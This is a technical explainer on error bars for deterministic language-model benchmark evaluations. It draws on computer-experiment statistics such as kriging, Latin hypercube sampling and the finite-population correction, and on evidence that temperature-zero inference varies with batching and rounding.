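# Statistical uncertainty in deterministic model evaluations: computer-experiment methods and sampling error bars

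## What a benchmark score can be uncertain about

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI language model can do, and they usually report each model's average score over the questions. Some add an error bar, as in "70%, give or take 3 points". To calculate it, they usually treat the questions as a random sample from a larger population of questions and estimate how much the average score could vary from one sample to another.

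Statisticians who work with computer simulations have another way of putting an error bar on a number. A car crash simulator gives the same output every time someone runs it on the same input, so there is no noise to average away. The statistician is uncertain about the output at inputs nobody has run yet, and since the late 1980s the field of "computer experiments" has developed methods for quantifying that uncertainty. A language model can behave much like such a simulator. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model picks its most probable next token, a word or piece of a word, at every step, so in principle the same question always gets the same answer. Whether the simulator methods also work for benchmarks depends on which uncertainty the error bar is meant to describe.

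### The bank, the population and the rerun

Call the benchmark's questions, with their scoring rules, the question bank, and let N be the number of questions in it. Treat the model as a function f that takes a question q and returns a score f(q), here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A deterministic run gives the same output whenever the input and all settings are the same. If every run is deterministic, the model's results on the bank form a fixed list of N zeros and ones, whether or not anyone has looked at it yet. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, set up the evaluation problem in just this way. The bank score B is the average of the list:

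B = [f(q₁) + f(q₂) + … + f(q_N)] / N

There is no probability in this definition. Anyone who runs all N questions knows B exactly.

The population score, μ, is the model's expected score over the wider population of questions that the bank is assumed to come from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this population as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and it is hard to define precisely. For a benchmark of school mathematics problems, it might be every problem that the same writers could have produced from the same instructions. Nobody can test the model on the whole population, so nobody observes μ.

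Whether an evaluator should care about the fixed bank of problems or the population depends on the use. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, picks the fixed bank for reporting a result on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, because a repeat of the evaluation would use those same problems. The population is the right target when the problems stand in for a kind of task, as when someone asks whether a training method makes models better at reasoning. Wu, Nair and Candès object to the population view because people curate benchmarks, often adding adversarial and edge cases, so a bank need not represent any population of real user queries.

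The correct width of an interval depends on whether the score is meant to describe new problems or only the ones tested. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and Choi (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems tested.

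Third, the list itself can vary between runs. Run-to-run variation is the difference between scores when the same model is given the same question again, and where it exists, f is not strictly a function. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove it. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), rerunning models on 902 school mathematics questions in 6,596 wordings, with greedy decoding and identical settings, changed between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes, about evenly in both directions. The inference software was not fully deterministic. On a bank of 1,000 questions, 2% is 20 changed results. If each were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, the bank score would typically move by about half a percentage point between runs. Although not negligible, this is small enough to set aside while working out the other two errors.

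### Splitting the error in two

Suppose an evaluator can't afford the whole bank and runs only n of the N questions. The average over those n is the estimate. Its distance from the population score splits as follows:

estimate − μ = (estimate − B) + (B − μ)

The first bracket is the approximation error, the gap between an estimate from n of the questions and the bank score. It arises because the other N − n questions have not been run. The second bracket is the question-sampling error, the gap between the bank score and the population score. It arises because a different set of N questions could have given a different bank score. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) use the same split in *Pro-Active Inference* to build an interval for a population mean from a partly observed finite list.

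The split is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the evaluator chose the n questions. Running more of the bank shrinks the approximation error, which reaches zero at n = N, but only a larger bank would reduce the question-sampling error.

### A bank of 1,000 questions

Suppose a deterministic model answers about 70% of a bank of N = 1,000 questions correctly. If an evaluator picks 200 of them at random without replacement, so none comes up twice, and the model gets 140 right, the estimated accuracy on the full bank is 70%.

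How far off might it be? The usual measure is the standard error, which is roughly the typical size of the gap between the estimate and its target if the evaluator repeated the random procedure many times. (Precisely, it is the standard deviation of the estimate over those repetitions.) It depends on how much single scores spread around their average and on how many of them the evaluator has. For scores of 0 and 1 with average p, the variance of a single score is p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, a right answer lies 0.3 above the average and a wrong one 0.7 below it, and the average squared distance is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The variance of an average of n independent draws is n times smaller, so the standard error for the population score is

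√(0.21 / 200) = 0.0324, or 3.24 points.

This is Miller's formula for right-or-wrong questions. Here p is itself an estimate, so the last digit deserves no great trust.

An uncertainty of 3.24 points is too large for the bank score, because the evaluator already has the model's results on a fifth of the bank. Only the other 800 questions can cause error. The approximation error equals 0.8 times the difference between the model's average on the 200 questions it answered and its average on the 800 it didn't. If the model would get 67% of those 800 right, the bank score is 67.6% and the estimate of 70% is 2.4 points too high.

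The standard error has to reflect this, and the adjustment that does so is the finite-population correction. Draws without replacement are not independent: each right answer that the evaluator draws leaves slightly fewer right answers among the remaining questions, so high and low draws tend to offset each other. Zuev (2013), in *Lecture 15. Accuracy of estimation of the population mean*, works this out. Any two draws have covariance −σ²/(N − 1), where σ² is the variance of the scores in the list, and adding up all the pairs gives

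variance of the estimate = (σ² / n) × (N − n) / (N − 1).

For a large bank the last factor is close to 1 − n/N, the share of the bank still unrun. In the example it is 0.8, and the standard error for the bank score is

√(0.8 × 0.21 / 200) = 0.0290, or 2.90 points.

The correction hardly matters when the sample is a small fraction of the bank. It lowers the standard error by about 5% when the sample is a tenth of the bank, by about 30% when it is half the bank, and to zero when n = N.

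Real benchmarks follow this pattern closely. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used complete tables of model results to measure the gap between the average score on a random subset and the average on the full benchmark. Over 44 text benchmarks, the mean absolute gap was 2.11 points for subsets of 20% and 1.05 points for subsets of 50%. The corrected formula predicts this halving, whereas the uncorrected formula predicts a gap of about 1.33 points for the 50% subsets. The 2.11-point gap is also close to the worked example, where a normally distributed error with a standard error of 2.90 has a mean absolute size of 2.3. That agreement is looser because the 44 benchmarks differ in size and difficulty.

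If the evaluator runs all 1,000 questions in the bank, there is no approximation error, and the standard error for the bank score is 0. But on the population view, those questions are still one of many possible samples, so the standard error for the population score is √(0.21 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 points.

| Questions run | Standard error for the bank score | Standard error for the population score |
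| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 of 1,000, at random | 2.90 points | 3.24 points |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 1.45 points |

These numbers fit together. The 2.90 is the approximation error of the 200-question estimate, the 1.45 is the question-sampling error of the bank, and the 3.24 is both at once:

2.90² + 1.45² = 8.4 + 2.1 = 10.5 = 3.24²

The squared standard errors add because the two errors are uncorrelated. A random subset of any bank matches that bank's score on average, even if the bank is unusually easy. In symbols, (σ²/n)(1 − n/N) + σ²/N = σ²/n. Independent run-to-run variation would add in the same way. The 37-question reasoning benchmark *Watson &amp; Holmes* (2026) has a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.08 on its own scoring scale and a question-sampling standard error of 0.15, which combine to 0.17.

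So the correction belongs in an error bar for the bank score, not in one for the population score. Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Variance Estimation for Superpopulation Parameters*, make this point for surveys, and add that leaving the correction out gives the right population answer under simple random sampling but not under every sampling design. The 1.45 points that remain after a complete run have an older parallel in censuses. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, argued that "a census is only a sample" when used as a basis for scientific generalization, although it must be complete to serve as a count of the people living on a given date.

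Question-sampling error is large for small question banks. The mathematics benchmark AIME25 has 30 questions, while MMLU-Pro has over 12,000. For a deterministic model that scores 70%, the question-sampling standard error would be 8.4 points on 30 questions and 0.4 points on 12,000. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) mentions that one widely used index ran AIME25 ten times per model and MMLU-Pro only once. Ten repeats at a non-zero temperature reduce the effect of run-to-run variation but leave the question-sampling error unchanged, because every run uses the same 30 questions.

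### What an interval promises

Evaluators often compute a 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 200 questions run, this gives 64.3% to 75.7% for the bank score and 63.6% to 76.4% for the population score.

The first of these intervals, 64.3% to 75.7%, is a 95% confidence interval for the bank score. If the evaluator repeatedly drew 200 questions from the same bank and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the bank score. The share of intervals that contain the true value is the procedure's coverage. The 95% is not the probability that the bank score lies in this particular range, because the bank score is a fixed number that either lies in it or doesn't. For the population score, the imagined repetition also includes collecting a fresh bank each time.

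Coverage is thus always defined over something random. In the bank example, only the choice of the 200 questions is random, because the model is deterministic. Ye gives an extreme case that matches a deterministic model, in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Running all the problems gives a score of 50% every time, with no sampling noise, yet an interval built for the population would still have a positive width.

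The 1.96 figure also assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for 200 questions but much less so for 15. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, therefore reports a second, more cautious interval that holds at any sample size. The same kind of bound for scores between 0 and 1 would widen the example's interval for the bank score from ±5.7 points to ±9.6. Ling and colleagues found that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If an evaluator reuses one random subset for many models and it happens to be easy, it raises most of their scores together, and many of the intervals can miss in the same direction.

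Unlike a confidence interval, a credible interval can be read as having a stated probability of containing the unknown value, given the data and a prior, which is a probability distribution for the value before the data came in. The interval therefore depends on the prior. If the evaluator initially considers every population score from 0 to 100% equally likely, 140 right out of 200 gives a 95% credible interval of about 63% to 76%, almost the same as the confidence interval. If earlier results from similar models instead suggest a score near 78%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same 140 right answers give about 70% to 79%. This interval is narrower, and it is better if the new model resembles the old ones. If it doesn't, the calculation does not guarantee that such intervals contain the true score 95% of the time.

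Both standard errors for the 200-question estimate depend on the evaluator having chosen the questions at random. Without random selection, 140 right answers out of 200 establish only that the bank score lies between 14% and 94%, since the model might fail or pass all of the other 800 questions. To narrow that range, the evaluator has to assume something about how f behaves on questions not yet run. Simulator statisticians routinely make such assumptions when they fit an emulator, a fast-running statistical model (often a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions) that predicts the simulator's output at new inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An evaluator who uses an emulator still has to account for approximation error, question-sampling error and run-to-run variation, and to establish which of these a method built for deterministic simulators can measure.

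## Deterministic simulators and two ways to put an interval on them

Engineers use deterministic simulators to work out how air flows over a wing, how a gas burns or how fast a transistor switches. Each run takes a set of input settings, such as temperatures and doses. One run can take hours, so engineers often have time for only a few dozen and have to predict the output at all other settings. Ordinary regression puts an error bar on such predictions, but it assumes that the data scatter randomly around the fitted curve, and a deterministic simulator's output has no random scatter.

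In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (1989), Sacks, Welch and colleagues dealt with this by modeling the output "as the realization of a stochastic process", which means treating the code's input-output function as a random draw from a specified family of functions. The runs made so far rule out most of the family, and the spread among the remaining functions at an untried input measures the uncertainty there.

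Several practices from laboratory statistics don't make sense for deterministic simulators. *Metamodels for Computer-Based Engineering Design* (Simpson, Peplinski and colleagues, 1997), a survey for engineers, lists the ones that Sacks and colleagues pointed out. Repeating a run adds no information. The gaps between a fitted curve and the observed outputs are systematic misfit, so the usual error bars computed from them have no obvious statistical meaning. The survey found engineers reporting F-tests, which compare a model's fit with random noise, on data that contained none.

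### A fixed function treated as a random draw

The method that Sacks and his coauthors adapted is kriging, which comes from geostatistics, where it predicts values between the places that someone has measured. In its simplest form the model is

Y(x) = β + Z(x).

Here x is the list of inputs, β is an unknown constant, and Z is a Gaussian process with mean zero and variance σ², so any finite set of its values is jointly normal. The kernel R(d) is the correlation between the outputs at two inputs a distance d apart. It equals 1 at distance zero and usually falls as the distance grows, so nearby inputs have similar outputs. More elaborate versions replace β with a regression on the inputs.

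Suppose the code has run at n inputs and returned the outputs y. Let C be the n × n table of correlations between those runs, c the list of correlations between the runs and a new input x₀, and 1 a list of ones. The best linear unbiased predictor is

ŷ(x₀) = b + c′C⁻¹(y − b1), where b = (1′C⁻¹y) / (1′C⁻¹1).

The number b is the estimate of β. The other term pulls the prediction away from b toward the outputs of nearby runs. The mean squared error of the prediction is

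MSE(x₀) = σ² [ 1 − c′C⁻¹c + (1 − 1′C⁻¹c)² / (1′C⁻¹1) ].

The 1 in the bracket stands for the uncertainty about Z(x₀) before any runs. The term c′C⁻¹c is the part the runs remove, and the last term adds back some uncertainty because β is estimated. *Designs for Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Schiller and Welch, 1989) derives both formulas for the general regression version.

At an input that the code has already run, the error is exactly zero. Suppose x₀ is the second of three inputs already run. Then c is the second column of C, so C⁻¹c = (0, 1, 0). The predictor gives that run all the weight and returns b + (y₂ − b) = y₂, the observed output. Both c′C⁻¹c and 1′C⁻¹c equal 1, so the bracket becomes 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Far from every run, the correlations in c fall to zero, so the prediction goes back to b and the mean squared error rises to σ²[1 + 1/(1′C⁻¹1)], a little more than the variance of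 the process.

### Three runs and three intervals

Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, illustrate the method with a single input between 0 and 1. Three runs of the code, at inputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, returned 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5. They set σ² = 0.05 and use the kernel exp(−20d²), which gives an estimated mean b of 0.524.

Take 0.65 as the new input, halfway between the two runs on the right. Its correlations with the three runs are 0.086, 0.638 and 0.638. Putting these into the predictor gives the three outputs weights of −0.195, 0.649 and 0.546, so the prediction is

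−0.195 × 0.7 + 0.649 × 0.3 + 0.546 × 0.5 = 0.331.

The weight on the run at 0.3 is negative because the function dropped steeply between 0.3 and 0.5, and a smooth function that is dropping steeply tends to keep dropping for a while. The bracket in the error formula comes to 0.269, so the mean squared error is 0.05 × 0.269 = 0.01345, and its square root is 0.116. Koehler and Owen set their 95% limits two root mean squared errors either side of the prediction, which gives 0.331 ± 0.232, or 0.10 to 0.56.

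The 20 in the kernel sets how quickly the correlation dies away. Call it θ. A small θ means a smooth, slowly changing function and a large θ a wiggly one. Koehler and Owen redraw the example with θ = 2 and θ = 100. At 0.65, with the same three runs and σ² still at 0.05, the formulas give these results:

| θ | Correlation between outputs 0.15 apart | Estimated mean b | Prediction at 0.65 | 95% interval |
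| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.280 | 0.268 to 0.291 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.331 | 0.099 to 0.563 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.479 | −0.009 to 0.966 |

The widest interval is 43 times as wide as the narrowest, although both use the same data. With θ = 2, three runs almost completely determine the curve between them. With θ = 100, a run 0.15 away provides so little information that the prediction is close to the estimated mean.

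Holding σ² fixed is a bit unfair, since in practice people estimate it from the runs. The maximum likelihood estimate is (y − b1)′C⁻¹(y − b1)/n, which is about 1.0 for θ = 2, 0.049 for θ = 20 and 0.027 for θ = 100. With these values, the intervals at 0.65 extend 0.05, 0.23 and 0.36 on either side of the prediction, so the widest is still about seven times as wide as the narrowest.

Three runs provide little information about θ. With σ² estimated for each θ, the likelihood for θ = 20 is about 14 times that for θ = 2, which is some evidence against the very smooth function. But the likelihood for θ = 100 is only about twice that for θ = 20, which is far too little evidence to choose between an interval from 0.10 to 0.56 and one that covers most of the range from 0 to 1.

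More runs help in estimating θ, but the estimate also depends on the rest of the model. Sacks and colleagues simulated methane combustion with seven inputs and 79 runs, and fitted the same data with three regression parts. The estimate of θ was 0.08 with a constant mean, 0.28 with a linear one and 12.4 with a quadratic one, though all three versions predicted about equally well. So θ describes what is left over after a particular regression, not a fixed property of the code.

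The 95% means that if a random process with exactly this kernel had generated the function, about 95% of the functions it could produce that pass through the three observed points would lie inside the interval at 0.65. But the code defines only one function, and as Koehler and Owen write, "Clearly, the true function is not 'generated' stochastically." They therefore also give the model a Bayesian reading, in which the Gaussian process is the prior for the function. With a very vague prior on β, the prediction and its error are the same as before, and the interval is a credible interval.

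Sacks and colleagues checked the model's error estimates directly in the combustion study. For the quadratic version, the model's estimate of the average squared prediction error was roughly 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁵. When they ran the code at 200 randomly chosen inputs, they measured 15.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The measured error was two to three times the estimate, so intervals built from the model would have been too narrow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7. They were satisfied that the order of magnitude was right, but warned that an error averaged over hypothetical functions may not properly measure the uncertainty about the actual one.

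### A fixed function with random inputs

The same chapter by Koehler and Owen describes an alternative that doesn't require a distribution over functions. The function f stays fixed, and the statistician chooses the inputs at random. This avoids the difficulty of choosing a prior. It also avoids the kriging formulas, which require solving n equations in n unknowns, a computation that grows with the cube of n. In their example, the simulator runs take an hour and the algebra takes a minute. With 24 times as many runs, the simulator takes a day and the algebra takes more than nine days.

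The natural quantity to estimate here is an average, such as the mean output over the whole range of inputs. If the statistician draws n inputs independently and uniformly from that range, the average of the n outputs estimates that mean, and its standard error follows from the same reasoning as for the 200-question estimate. Random selection from a question bank, which a later section covers, also relies on this reasoning. However, a simulator with continuous inputs has infinitely many possible runs, so the statistician can never run them all and no finite-population correction applies.

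Independent draws are wasteful because most of them may, by chance, land at one end of an important input's range. A regular grid avoids this, but the number of runs grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs with five settings each take 5⁵ = 3,125 runs, which still try only five values of each input. An average over a fixed grid also provides no standard error, because the grid points aren't random.

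Latin hypercube sampling spreads the runs evenly along every input and keeps them random. Take 25 runs and five inputs. The statistician

1. divides the range of each input into 25 equal bins,
2. shuffles the bin numbers 1 to 25 separately for each input,
3. gives the first run the first bin in each of the five shuffled lists, the second run the second bin, and so on,
4. picks a random position inside each bin.

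Every input then has exactly one run in each of its 25 bins, and the inputs are combined at random. McKay, Conover and Beckman introduced the method in 1979, in a paper that Koehler and Owen describe as widely considered the first on computer experiments.

Michael Stein worked out in 1987 how much this gains. His result splits the function into parts:

f(x) = m + α₁(x₁) + … + α_p(x_p) + e(x)

Here m is the overall mean. Each α_j is a main effect, the average change in the output that comes from moving input j alone. The remainder e contains the interactions, meaning whatever depends on combinations of inputs. With independent draws, the variance of the estimated mean is

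(1/n) × (mean square of all the main effects + mean square of e).

With a Latin hypercube it is

(1/n) × (mean square of e), plus a term that shrinks faster than 1/n.

The main effects drop out because the runs cover each input evenly, so the high and low values of each α_j nearly cancel in every sample.

The made-up function f = 10x₁ + 4x₂ + 12(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), with both inputs between 0 and 1, shows the size of the gain. Its mean is 7 and its variance is 10.67, of which the main effect of x₁ contributes 8.33, the main effect of x₂ 1.33, and the interaction 1.00. With 25 independent runs, the standard error is √(10.67/25) = 0.65. With a Latin hypercube of 25 runs, it is about √(1/25) = 0.20, which independent sampling would need about 267 runs to match. If the function had only the interaction term, the Latin hypercube would have almost no advantage.

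Koehler and Owen say that designs like Latin hypercube sampling improve accuracy but make the variance harder to estimate. The 25 outputs in a Latin hypercube sample still vary because of the main effects, so the ordinary formula, applied to their spread, gives a standard error of about 0.65 when the true value is 0.20. A more basic obstacle for benchmarks is that the method needs inputs with a scale along which to spread the runs, and a list of test questions has no such scale unless someone constructs one.

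An interval from random inputs has its stated coverage whatever the function looks like, provided that n is large enough for the normal approximation to hold, but the method is less precise about individual inputs. Koehler and Owen extend it by fitting a regression to the randomly chosen runs and using the randomness in the inputs to get standard errors for the coefficients. At a single new input, those standard errors measure uncertainty about the best-fitting regression but leave out the gap between that regression and f. A Gaussian process gives an interval for f at the new input directly. It can also give one for an average, which is how the ProEval method in a later section uses it on benchmarks.

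Koehler and Owen treat the choice between the two approaches as unavoidable: "Randomness is required in order to generate probability or confidence intervals." The prediction of 0.331 at input 0.65 has a definite approximation error whether or not anything is random. To say that the error is below 0.232 with 95% probability, the statistician needs a probability distribution, which a deterministic code doesn't supply. The distribution has to come from a prior over functions or from a random choice of inputs. Without either, the statistician can give only worst-case bounds, such as the largest gap between the prediction and the code's output over all inputs, which Simpson and colleagues note may be very difficult to compute.

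An evaluator who finds it artificial to imagine a population of questions therefore can't avoid imagined randomness just by switching to a Gaussian process. The switch replaces an assumption about where the questions came from with one about how the model's scores vary from question to question. If the evaluator actually chooses the questions at random, that randomness is real.

### The dispute over exact interpolation

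A basic kriging curve passes exactly through every observed output. Many statisticians add a nugget, a small noise variance that lets the curve miss the data. In the formulas above, the nugget raises each run's correlation with itself in the table C from 1 to 1 + g, where g is the nugget divided by σ².

In the three-run example with θ = 20 and g = 0.1, the prediction at 0.5 is 0.333, and the 95% interval for the smooth curve runs from 0.20 to 0.47. But the code has already returned 0.3 at that point. For anyone who wants the code's output there, the nugget has replaced a known value with a wrong estimate and an error bar. Simpson and colleagues argue that the fitted curve should pass exactly through each point and interpolate between them, because there is no random error to smooth away.

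Gramacy and Lee, in *Cases for the nugget in modeling computer experiments*, accept that many codes are deterministic but recommend a nugget anyway. Part of their argument is that a simulator only approximates the real world, so reproducing its every value makes little sense. That is a good reason to smooth if the target is the physical system, but not if it is the code's own output.

Their other argument does apply to the code's output. The basic model assumes that the function varies equally quickly everywhere and that the statistician has chosen the right kernel, and both assumptions are usually false to some degree. A curve forced through every point can then swing wildly between the points or have intervals that are far too narrow. A nugget can help by letting the curve pass near the points instead of exactly through them.

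They tested this by fitting functions from many different sets of runs and recording how often a 90% interval contained the true value at inputs that the model had not seen. The averages were:

| Function | Runs used | With a nugget | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth curve with one narrow dip, one input | 10 | 85% | 65% |
| Exponential surface, two inputs | 20 | 90% | 87% |
| Friedman test function, five inputs | 25 | 92% | 88% |
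| Optimizer that sometimes stops at the wrong minimum, one input | 20 | 85% | 73% |
| Roll force on a NASA rocket booster, three inputs | About 150 | 92% | 87% |

The curve with the dip is the most extreme case. In the worst of its 100 sets of runs, the intervals without a nugget contained the function over only 6.5% of the input range. With a nugget, the worst figure was 32%, which is also poor. The two approaches differed less in accuracy. On another one-input function, the average squared error over 10,000 random sets of 20 runs was 0.185 with a nugget and 0.193 without, but the best individual fits came from exact interpolation.

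These coverage figures average over inputs and, for most of the functions, also over random sets of runs. Gramacy and Lee had to choose inputs at random to test whether an interval from a random-function model works on one particular function, even though the model was supposed to make that random choice unnecessary. The combustion check also used 200 random inputs.

Chen, Loeppky and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis Methods for Computer Experiments*, looked at the nugget again and found little benefit in prediction accuracy. They didn't find it harmful, but wrote that it "does not convert a poor predictor into an acceptable one". On the borehole function, a standard test case with eight inputs, the estimated nugget was zero or typically less than a millionth of the process variance, and including it made essentially no difference. When they returned to the Friedman function with 25 runs,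 the prediction error was at least 20% of the error from guessing the mean, and often much more, with or without a nugget. Using 50 runs improved the predictions dramatically, but the nugget still had a negligible effect.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Gramacy and Lee mostly measured coverage. For the Friedman function, they deliberately used a kernel with the same θ for all five inputs, which doesn't suit that function. Chen and colleagues also found that the nugget modestly improved coverage on this function, but in many of their repetitions the intervals still contained the true value far less often than they should have.

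Other modelling choices also affected coverage, but not consistently. On the borehole function, intervals that treated the estimated kernel as known were too narrow, while a Bayesian method that allowed for uncertainty about the kernel came close to the nominal 95% coverage. On the Nilson–Kuusk model, the same Bayesian method had coverage below 95%, while intervals using an estimated kernel from a more flexible family had nearly the nominal coverage. Chen and colleagues speak of "considerable uncertainty about the uncertainty". A nugget looks like a reasonable hedge against a wrong kernel, but it can't be relied on to give the stated coverage.

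Gramacy and Lee's remaining argument is that deterministic output can look random. NASA's rocket simulator solves its equations by repeated approximation and sometimes reaches a wrong solution. Two almost identical inputs can then give quite different outputs, even though each gives the same output every time. Gramacy and Lee compare this to a function that adds a random-looking number to its result, using the input as the seed of the random number generator. Such a function is repeatable, but it would be foolish to draw a smooth curve through every value. Right-or-wrong scores on test questions may well behave like this, since two similar questions can score 1 and 0.

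This kind of jaggedness is a property of the function, so rerunning the code won't reveal it or average it away. The dispute doesn't extend to code whose output varies between runs. In that case, Gramacy and Lee would include a nugget "without hesitation", and Chen and colleagues call a noise term natural for data with random errors. An evaluator who wants to use exact interpolation on a language model at temperature zero therefore has to check that repeated runs give the same output.

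## Whether temperature-zero runs are deterministic

Even with greedy decoding, which should make a language model repeatable, the same prompt often produces different text because of rounding errors in the model's arithmetic.

### How the same prompt produces different text

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

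A language model adds up long lists of numbers each time it scores the candidates for the next token. The operations that generate text normally fix the order of addition in advance, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave the same result to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejected the common explanation that output varies at temperature zero because the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

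The order of addition changes because of other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch for speed, and how its software divides up each sum depends partly on the batch size. Each core can add up a whole list when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a list among several cores and combine their partial sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the person sending the prompt cannot see or control.

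The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) gives an example from two answers to the same question. At the first token where the answers differed, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts diverged from there.

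Such flips are rare at any single step. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, compared batched runs of five downloadable models with a fixed reference calculation and found that 0.3% to 1.3% of steps produced a different token. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the rate was 0.48%. If every step carried that risk, a 200-token answer would have a 62% chance of diverging, and a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens would almost certainly diverge.

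The calculation is still deterministic in the sense that a server returns the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests in the same batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text alone twice before running it in a batch, and the two solo runs always produced the same tokens. They describe the disturbance as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than noise, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics. A hosted language model is therefore like a simulator with an extra input that changes between runs and that the user can't observe.

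### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab tested whether Qwen3-235B, a large downloadable model, gives the same output every time at temperature zero. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the variety must have come from later near-ties, because this first split set apart only eight texts.

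The lab then replaced the standard GPU kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation in this set-up, but the test covered only one prompt and one model, and the lab did not score the answers.

### Changed text and changed scores

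Outputs at temperature zero can vary without changing a benchmark score, which changes only if an answer switches between right and wrong. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code in each experiment, and every version was correct. The versions differed in details such as variable names and comments.

Yuan and colleagues showed that scores can change too. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the comparison in three number formats, including BF16, a common 16-bit format, and FP32, which uses 32 bits and rounds far more finely.

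In BF16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a benchmark of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500. In FP32, the standard deviation was 0 on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500. The two models that don't write long chains of reasoning had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.9 points on these benchmarks in BF16, so they varied less than the reasoning model on AIME'24.

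The standard deviation of 9.15 points should be treated with some caution. If each of the 30 answers had been settled by a separate coin toss, it would have been √(0.25/30), or 9.13 points, and the model is unlikely to have been guessing on every problem. The estimate may be too high, since it comes from only twelve values, or some set-ups may have shifted many answers in the same direction. It also reflects changes in hardware and batch size, which are a more severe test than rerunning the same set-up.

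To test the effect of batching alone, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B one prompt in five conditions: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 produced a different text, starting at token 58. When Verma repeated the series five more times, every run produced the same text. The first result shows that batching can change a greedy answer, but one prompt isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

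Two larger tests used GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. One turned on prefix caching, which lets the server reuse earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text. The other changed the attention backend, the software that computes attention, one of the model's main operations. The table compares these results with those of Yuan and colleagues.

| What changed | Model and benchmark | Texts that differed | Effect on accuracy |
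| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs and batch size, in BF16 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | Over 90% | Standard deviation of 1.04 points |
| GPUs and batch size, in FP32 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 2.2% | Standard deviation of 0.12 points |
| Prefix caching | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 46.9% | −0.1 points on average |
| Prefix caching | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 43.3% | +0.9 points on average |
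| Attention backend | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 55.1% | 90.2% with one, 92.6% with the other |

The average change for Qwen3-8B was only −0.1 points because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. With caching on, 1.5% of the questions went from right to wrong and about 1.4% from wrong to right. On a bank of 1,000 questions, that would be 29 changed results but a difference of only one question in the bank score. Someone who reports only the bank score can ignore this, but it matters more when fitting an emulator to the question-by-question results, because some of those results would come out differently next time.

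Small differences between runs can grow larger over longer tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested six AI agents, each a combination of a model and the software that lets it use tools, on 500 programming tasks, running each agent ten times at temperature zero. The standard deviation of an agent's score was between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and the most variable agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. All six agents' scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the model's recommended temperature. Rounding explains only part of this variation, since the tools can also respond differently between runs.

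### What it costs to remove the variation

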